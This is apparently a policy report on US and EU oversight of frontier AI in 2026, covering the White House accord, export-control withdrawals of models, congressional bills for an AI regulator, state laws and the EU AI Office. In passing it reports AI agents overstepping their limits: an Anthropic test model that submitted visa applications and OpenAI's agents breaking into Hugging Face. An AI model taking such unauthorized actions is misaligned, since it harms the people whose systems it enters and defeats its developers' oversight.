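On 29 September Trump received the heads of the main AI companies at the White House, and six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign. Trump published the document as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed an order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and executive documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, instead. Researchers generally keep that term for systems far more capable than people, so Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the safety newsletter *AISN #83*, warned readers that in the accord it means AI in general.

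The accord calls for four layers of control at each company: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). The accord included no dates. The companies agreed on dates only after a meeting with the administration, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

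| Layer | What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal monitoring | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent audit | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

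A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and no deadline applies to finishing an audit. The minimum standards are the company's own, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without assessing whether those rules are adequate.

The layers are still sensible because they address a weakness that OpenAI's accident exposed. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. An internal team might raise such a concern earlier, and an auditor or a board committee can hear it if managers ignore it. How much this helps depends on whether the auditor can see the relevant records and tell anyone outside the company.

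The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but found that it left other questions about governing frontier models unanswered. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance presented cooperation with the companies as the alternative to regulating them.

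### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to oversee this work, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the US securities regulator, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department; Scott Kupor, a former venture capital executive who took over the federal personnel office in 2025; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the Federal Trade Commission the same year. Trump chose all four, and Clayton reports to him as intelligence director, so the force answers to the president.

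The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force ordered a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models, and did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.

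Michael's task is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about break-ins, hacks and "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. An effective system could help fill the gap in incident reporting that Schwab and colleagues identified, but it depends on companies to report their own failures. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but did not say what the penalty would be.

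### Whether this amounts to approval before release

In December the newsletter Transformer described a Senate bill that would bar the release of any advanced model without approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that such a law would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If they are right, the United States already practises pre-approval, which Sacks told G-20 ministers would be a disaster.

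In the summer of 2026, a Commerce Department export control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, entirely. Intelligence officials had warned about the models' ability to attack computer systems, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026).

In the second case, in late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, according to a source familiar with the request cited in CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI complied, but said in public that such vetting should not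 become the norm. It hoped to offer the model widely within weeks. The restrictions were costly but temporary, and by the autumn both companies were selling newer flagship models to the public.

The government relied on very different legal authority in the two cases. The Commerce Department acted under export control law, which lets it require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. Its regulations also treat giving such technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company that sells a model online cannot easily tell which users are foreign citizens, which may be why an order about exports cut off Americans' access to the models too.

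Officials made a request to OpenAI, and accounts of it mention no legal order. But the officials reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as the models Anthropic had just withdrawn, so OpenAI had good reason to expect an order of its own if it refused. The subtitle of the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly calls the June order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications".

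Officials have also used requests to influence who tests a model. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute until it could make sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

Hashim and colleagues are right about the most important cases. For at least a few weeks, officials decided who could use a leading American model, and a licensing agency could hardly have done more. In ordinary cases, though, a developer that has heard nothing from the government may go ahead unless an official who objects acts, whereas a licensing law would make it wait for approval. Officials have acted on cyber capabilities, and the June order's tests measure only those, so officials might overlook a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help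 design a biological weapon. Developers of open-weight models appear to face no review at all.

The arrangement resembles an unwritten power to halt AI models, which officials can use before release if they learn of a model in time. The voluntary reviews help them do so. Developers who submit a model have no assurance that approval will protect them from a later order, and no published standard for predicting what officials will decide.

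Supporters and opponents of regulation both dislike this arrangement. Thierer, an opponent, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would prove more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants binding oversight, said the work belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A statute could leave the government with less power than it has now. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

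### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

In September, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with people who misuse frontier models. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that has done most to apply ordinary consumer law to AI companies. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in almost every industry. Sacks's argument that AI is already regulated relies on laws like this one. Two of the commission's cases illustrate the reach of such laws.

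DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. It paid $193,000 and agreed to notify past subscribers. It may no longer claim that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence. The FTC finalized the settlement order in February 2025, after Trump had taken office.

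Rytr sold an AI writing assistant whose features included generating customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool produced detailed reviews with claims unrelated to what the user had typed, and that some subscribers had generated very large numbers of them. In December 2024, the FTC issued an order barring Rytr from offering the feature. Ferguson, then one of five commissioners, voted against the case, arguing that a tool is not illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to look for orders that burdened AI innovation. A year after the Rytr order, with Ferguson as chair, the commission set it aside, saying that the complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation.

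Consumer law worked well against a company that made false claims about its own product, and the order against it outlasted a change of president. The law was much less secure against a company whose product helped other people deceive, where the outcome changed with the commission's leadership. Frontier models mostly raise the second kind of problem. The FTC also acts after the fact and generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under this law, so an order mainly makes later breaches punishable. However, the Rytr reversal has a public record, which the frontier reviews lack. The commission published the complaint, the dissent, the order and its reasons for withdrawing it, so anyone can judge whether Ferguson was right.

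### The arrangement judged by the five questions

The US government has strong power over AI through export controls and almost none elsewhere. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw its flagship models. The Super Intelligence Force, however, has to rely on warnings to obtain accident reports, and CAISI remains a testing institute that cannot compel companies to act. An export order can stop a model, but it is a clumsy way to get a particular fault fixed. A regulator with the power to set conditions would often have a less disruptive remedy.

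The government has more expert staff to draw on than the size of CAISI suggests. The NSA employs some of the world's best computer security specialists, and classified work lets reviewers compare a model's abilities with attacks unknown to the public. The government has less expertise in other risks. In 2024, Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer spends. Drawing reviewers from several agencies also makes it hard for any one team to build up experience, which is the main benefit supporters expect from a single AI agency.

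Speed is the arrangement's greatest advantage. The administration went from a presidential order to an agreed framework in about two months, and from the accord to its first deadlines in about three. By contrast, most measures in one bill before Congress would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Officials could also revise their plans quickly, as when they cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30 before it took effect. When Mythos appeared, no legislature had written a law for a model that could find software flaws so well, but the government responded within weeks.

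Much of this speed comes from skipping the steps that protect companies and the public. Officials do not have to publish a draft or respond to comments, and the next president could drop the framework as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. Tech executives complained in June that the White House and the Commerce Department were giving them conflicting directions. Companies also have few ways to contest a decision they think is mistaken. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on court review of agency action, so a developer cannot sue simply because an order was arbitrary. It can appeal within the Commerce Department, or argue in court that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond what the act allows. A developer that complies with an informal request may have no decision to appeal.

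Independence is the weakest point. The president appoints the people who review models, and he has said that he wants the companies to win a race with China. He could press reviewers to approve a model too early or to punish a company he dislikes, and because the rules are secret, outsiders would struggle to detect either. External auditors alone won't solve this problem, because the companies they examine will choose and pay them. Listed companies also pay their own financial auditors, but since 2002 a federal board has inspected the larger audit firms and can discipline them. The commitments the White House published contain nothing comparable for AI auditors.

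The arrangement has had a measurable effect: developers withdrew or restricted at least three frontier models because officials objected. Most AI bodies cannot offer evidence of this kind. It is much harder to tell whether the public was safer as a result. OpenAI argued that keeping GPT-5.6 from companies and security teams left critical infrastructure more exposed, since defenders could not use it to find flaws in their own systems. The government has not published the test results that would show whether the danger justified the delay, or what changed when the restrictions ended.

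## Bills in Congress for a federal AI regulator

A law could replace these improvised and partly secret arrangements with published rules and a right of appeal. Members of Congress have proposed such laws since 2023. In September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that Congress had dozens of AI bills before it. As of 5 December 2026, it had not passed a bill that creates an AI regulator.

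### From licensing plans to detailed bills

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should set up an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, adopted the idea in a short framework. It proposed an independent body to license and audit developers of the most capable models and of AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. A broader bill from Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch would have created a five-member Digital Platform Commission, modelled on the Federal Communications Commission, to oversee large online platforms, including some that offer AI-generated content.

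Neither plan reached a vote. Altman, the industry's best-known supporter of licensing, had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again that September with a bill that would start with testing and leave the choice of regulator until later. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a compulsory testing programme, and developers that refused to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department would have until day 360 to recommend a permanent system. MIRI, a research institute that wants much stricter limits on AI, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the recommendation could include licensing,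 a new agency or even nationalisation.

Other members have chosen different departments. A House bill from July 2026 would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). But the bills that describe a regulator's daily work in the most detail all place the regulator in the Commerce Department.

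The first of these was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of more than 250 pages that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. In July they moved its rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published the draft text of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day.

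| Bill | Body, within the Commerce Department | Who tests or audits | Approval before release? | Power to halt a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | CAISI, moved out of NIST | Licensed private auditors; CAISI also evaluates models | No | No clear power to make a developer act on an audit | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | An under secretary for AI security | Licensed private verifiers | No | Secretary can suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
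| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A new regulator | Private verifiers | No | Government can block dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator | Private verifiers | Yes | Government can block dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | CAISI, as regulator | Government evaluators inside companies | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards | Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders | Leaves stronger laws in place |

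The bills became stronger over those six months. In the commentary *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but pointed out that it might let a developer hire an auditor and then ignore the findings. The July bill added emergency orders, with civil penalties of up to $10 million for disobeying one, according to PolicyRisk. By December, three bills proposed giving the government power to block a model, according to Hashim and colleagues.

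Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill because it also covers research inside a company. CAISI could require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and on the resources it puts into developing them. It could also require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. An approval rule that applied only at release could not do that. SAFE evaluators would examine models before companies used them internally, so the bill would also cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

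SAFE's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months after passage. A company that released a model every two months would release nine in that time. The U.S. House of Representatives' original *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was faster on paper. It would give the under secretary 180 days to write the main rules, and require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor within a year. But the bill also required the usual draft and public comment period, which would leave a new office little time to recruit the people who would write the rules.

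Another defect in the July text is that it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the under secretary can raise that threshold but not lower it. The under secretary must take into account improvements in algorithms, but these let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10²⁶, so the bill could have missed some of the models that worried officials most.

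### Private verifiers or government inspectors

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would delegate testing to private verifiers licensed by the government. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, prefers this to writing technical standards into law because verifiers can change their methods as models change. The Cato Institute adds that private verifiers could protect companies from a government that invents safety problems to punish them.

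Developers could undermine audits by choosing lenient auditors. Bullock describes how this could happen under an Illinois law that requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for those audits. Developers pay their auditors, so auditors compete to cause them the least trouble.

The July FRONTIER Act tries to change that incentive. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding. It would lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers good reason to report faults, but they may report too many, much as the FDA supervisor in Miller's story preferred to delay a safe drug. The bill partly guards against this by defining protection as acceptable when a model's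 expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so verifiers would have to consider the benefits lost by withholding a good model.

Government inspectors would have no customers to please, but politicians could pressure them more easily. CAISI staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office by November 2026, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary who licenses private verifiers, so that system is open to political pressure too. A regulator inside a Cabinet department is quick to set up because it can use the department's lawyers and budget, but it is much less independent than the commission Bennet and Welch proposed.

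Either system needs people who can examine a frontier model. The June draft's $100 million a year would be ten times what Congress allowed for the AI Safety Institute in 2024. The July bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to monitor whether there are enough qualified verifiers. If there were only two or three, the under secretary would find it hard to revoke a verifier's licence, because the others might not be able to take on its work.

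### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

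This wait would restrict the developer's own use of a model, so it would slow research directly, unlike the release queue that Sacks predicted in Chapel Hill. A company that made one such leap a year would go without its best research tool for 16 to 25 percent of the year, though its staff could keep using the older model. If large leaps came every two or three months, the wait could take up the whole interval between them.

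Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some basis, because rules cost a small company more relative to its size. The July FRONTIER Act has an upper tier for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years and a lower tier that starts at $1 billion. If continuous outside assessment cost $20 million a year, it would equal about 0.6 percent of annual AI spending for a company at the bottom of the upper tier and 6 percent for one at the bottom of the lower tier.

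The bill's sponsors addressed this by requiring continuous assessment only in the upper tier, though developers in the lower tier would still need an annual audit. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier Senate bill on extreme AI risks, published by GovInfo, also said that new requirements should not bar new entrants. Amodei's wait would mainly delay whichever company had just made a leap, giving rivals time to catch up. That makes it an odd rule for a market leader to want if its only aim is to shut out competitors, though a leader could still gain if the evaluators adopted its internal practices as their standard.

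Companies can also capture policy by keeping the regulator weak or preventing its creation. Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss call this "corrosive capture" in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* accuses opponents of regulation of doing this for a year by disrupting executive orders, trying to override state laws and stalling a federal framework. If Sacks is right to suspect Anthropic because it might benefit from its own proposal, the same suspicion applies to investors and developers who would benefit from having no regulator.

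Anthropic's behaviour supports both suspicions. Hashim found the draft bill that the company circulated in October much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thought it read as if business interests had won out over safety concerns. Its weakness resembled corrosive capture. Amodei's plan a month later was considerably stricter. A company's support or opposition is therefore a poor guide to whether a bill would lead to regulatory capture. Better guides are who writes the safety standard, who picks the auditor and what happens after a bad audit. SAFE is better protected on the first point than either version of FRONTIER, because the government would set the standards that models must meet.

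### Why none of the bills has passed

Several obstacles have held up these bills, and some are much more serious than others.

No single committee is responsible for AI. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put the Energy Department in charge of the testing programme, but the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, had championed a ban on state AI laws. Split jurisdiction gives more people a chance to stop a bill, even without an open dispute.

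Committees can act on modest proposals. In June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing party leaders for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same day that senators expected no movement on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill or two others.

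The hardest dispute has been over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but only Congress could override them outright.

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill before Trahan agreed, after Anthropic announced Mythos. Their June draft would create a federal regulator in return for a three-year override of any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups within ten days.

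The clause's wording mattered so much, Bullock explains, because courts applying similar clauses usually look at what a state law does, whatever its text says. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots for children might be struck down if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock expects the clause would have overridden parts of laws in Texas, California and Colorado, as well as stronger laws that states might pass by 2029. He therefore thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, though he praised the regulator it would create.

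The July bill had a narrower clause that covered only catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and left states free to protect consumers and minors, according to BillTrack50. By September, many groups would not accept even that clause. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked for binding federal standards that states could exceed. The three December texts follow that approach. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling".

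Preemption was also the concession that the bill's supporters could offer Republicans and AI companies in return for accepting a regulator. Without it, Trahan has lost Obernolte as a formal cosponsor, although the two are still talking. The only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills is Maloy of Utah, who wants her state to be free to set its own safeguards.

Trump could veto any bill that passed both chambers, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. No such bill has reached him yet. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state AI laws and not create a new federal rule-making body for AI. The December bills do the opposite on both points. The administration's views have shifted since March, and MONITOR would formalise much of what officials already do, but in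 September Vance still presented cooperation as the alternative to regulation. Democrats will be able to schedule votes when they take control of Congress in January 2027, but an override would still need support from many Republicans.

**Campaign money.** In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a group of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It began with more than $100 million, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It soon announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's frontier AI bill, who was running for Congress. This showed other politicians that sponsoring such a bill could bring well-funded opposition. Nobody can show that the money changed a particular vote in Congress. In February 2026,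 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Congress can still create an AI regulator with broad discretion if it grants that discretion plainly, but vague drafting is now risky. The June draft would let CAISI issue "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the audit system. Bullock says CAISI might try to use that phrase to penalise a developer that ignored an audit, but doubts it is safe to rely on, given how sceptical courts have become. Lawmakers could solve this by stating the penalty in the bill, but it is harder to list every power a regulator will need for models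 that do not exist yet.

Congress used to have more expert help with questions about technology. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies for members. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut the office's funding, then about $20 million a year, and it closed. The Government Accountability Office has done some similar work since, and expanded its technology team in 2019. Members still differ widely in what they know. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, described spending four years learning about AI from experts and companies, and doubted that everyone in Congress had done the same. Losing the office probably delayed the drafting of good bills and made members rely more on companies for advice, but it cannot explain why bills as detailed as the December ones have yet to pass.

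Time is now the biggest problem for these bills, because any that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Preemption and the veto will still be the main obstacles in the next Congress, and they will be hard to overcome together, since restoring preemption might win Trump's signature but lose the Democrats whose votes the bill needs.

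### What the states have built

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that states kept passing AI laws while the federal government tried to discourage them. California and New York have gone furthest towards giving state officials a permanent role in overseeing frontier developers, though neither state requires approval before a model is released.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, divides oversight among existing state offices. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

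The law has led companies, including xAI, to publish their frameworks. Bullock describes xAI's as bare-bones and cursory, but thinks it still complies because the law doesn't let anyone demand the detail that competitors provide. It is unknown whether the incident reports have made anyone safer, because developers send them in confidence and the emergency office's first anonymised public summary is not due until January 2027.

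New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers. Hochul had first proposed replacing the bill's text with the wording of California's SB 53, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The final law borrows heavily from SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The department already supervises banks and insurers, and the act gives it some power to write rules. That makes the new office the closest thing to a dedicated AI regulator in the United States, although it cannot license models or block their release.

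Bullock doubts, for constitutional and practical reasons, that a state financial regulator can supervise software companies in California as rigorously as the Commerce Department could. The office has not yet had a chance to show whether it can, because developers' duties under the RAISE Act do not begin until 1 January 2027.

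## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, while Congress is still debating a law of this kind. The Act regulates AI systems according to how people use them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and a longer set of "high-risk" uses that includes marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. The Act also regulates general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. National authorities handle much of the oversight of AI systems, while the AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules on models. Few dedicated AI agencies exist, and the Office is the largest with legal powers over general-purpose models.

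### A regulator inside the Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office within its own digital department in early 2024. The office is not a separate legal entity, and the AI Act gives the powers over AI models to the Commission. The office's staff therefore investigate, while the commissioners, who are politicians nominated by national governments, are responsible for any fines.

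National governments had asked the Commission whether the office was independent enough to take on more work, and whether it should become an agency. In December 2025 the Commission replied, in slides included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that the office did not need to become an agency because the Commission already enforces competition law and other digital laws itself. It added that the Act's independence requirements for national market regulators do not apply to the office, which has the powers of such a regulator without formally being one.

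Placing the office inside the Commission gave it lawyers and procedures from the start. It also exposes the office to trade politics, because the Commission negotiates with Washington for the EU and most frontier developers are American. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Commissioners might therefore go easy on a developer for trade reasons, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

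### What the office can order

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains that the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or loss of control.

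The office's powers increase in three steps, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out.

1. Information. The office can require technical documents, training-data summaries and reports on a model.
2. Evaluation. If the documents are not enough, or independent experts raise an alarm, the office can examine the model or appoint experts to do so. The developer must give access, including to source code.
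3. Measures. The office can require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

At the second and third steps, the office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case, as it often does in competition law.

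The third step is a power to halt. The Act does not generally require models to be approved before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the compute threshold for systemic risk, but it can release the model without waiting for an answer. Sacks's warning about a queue therefore does not apply to the office, though it would if the EU later made developers wait for an evaluation.

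| Rules broken | Who enforces them | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million |
| Banned practices | AI Office or national authorities | 7% of turnover or €35 million |
| Most other duties on AI systems | AI Office or national authorities | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Rules for AI that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor | €1.5 million for a banned practice, €750,000 otherwise |

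For large companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3 percent sets the limit for any developer with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that it would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Even €15 million is far above the limit per violation in California's law. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1 percent or €7.5 million for developers that ignore an information request or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3 percent limit to those failures too.

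### Sharing the work with national governments

National authorities enforce the rules on most AI systems. The AI Office handles a system when the same company also makes the underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, coordinates the national authorities and advises the Commission, but doesn't decide cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members compared their experience of market surveillance and banned practices at the Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026.

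A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, which is one of the triggers for an evaluation. The panel had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That first meeting came nearly two years after the Act entered into force, but an alert before enforcement began would have been of little use because the office could not yet compel an evaluation.

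The national part of the system has been slower. Most governments, including those of Germany and France, missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. Counts differ because some governments had announced a choice but not passed the law that would make it official. A year later the Commission was still reminding governments that enforcement depended on authorities that were "properly designated and adequately resourced". The EU had seen a similar problem with its privacy law, the GDPR, which relies on national authorities that vary in funding and willingness to act. The drafters of the AI Act avoided this problem for models by putting the Commission in charge of them.

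Spain acted earliest, adopting the statute of its AI supervision agency, AESIA, in August 2023, before the EU had agreed on the final text of the Act. The agency began work in A Coruña in June 2024, fourteen months before the Act's rules on penalties applied. AESIA's best-documented work has been guidance. In December 2025 it published sixteen practical guides to the high-risk rules, drawing on a government trial with twelve AI systems. The guides gave companies free, detailed help eight months before the rules were due to apply. The EU then postponed those rules, so the agency has had little chance to show whether it can enforce them. Spain's experience suggests that starting early helps an agency train staff and advise companies, but that the law's timetable still limits what even a purpose-built agency can do.

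### The code of practice

The Act lets developers of general-purpose models show that they comply by following a code of practice, because formal technical standards would have taken years to write. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the duties for general-purpose models began.

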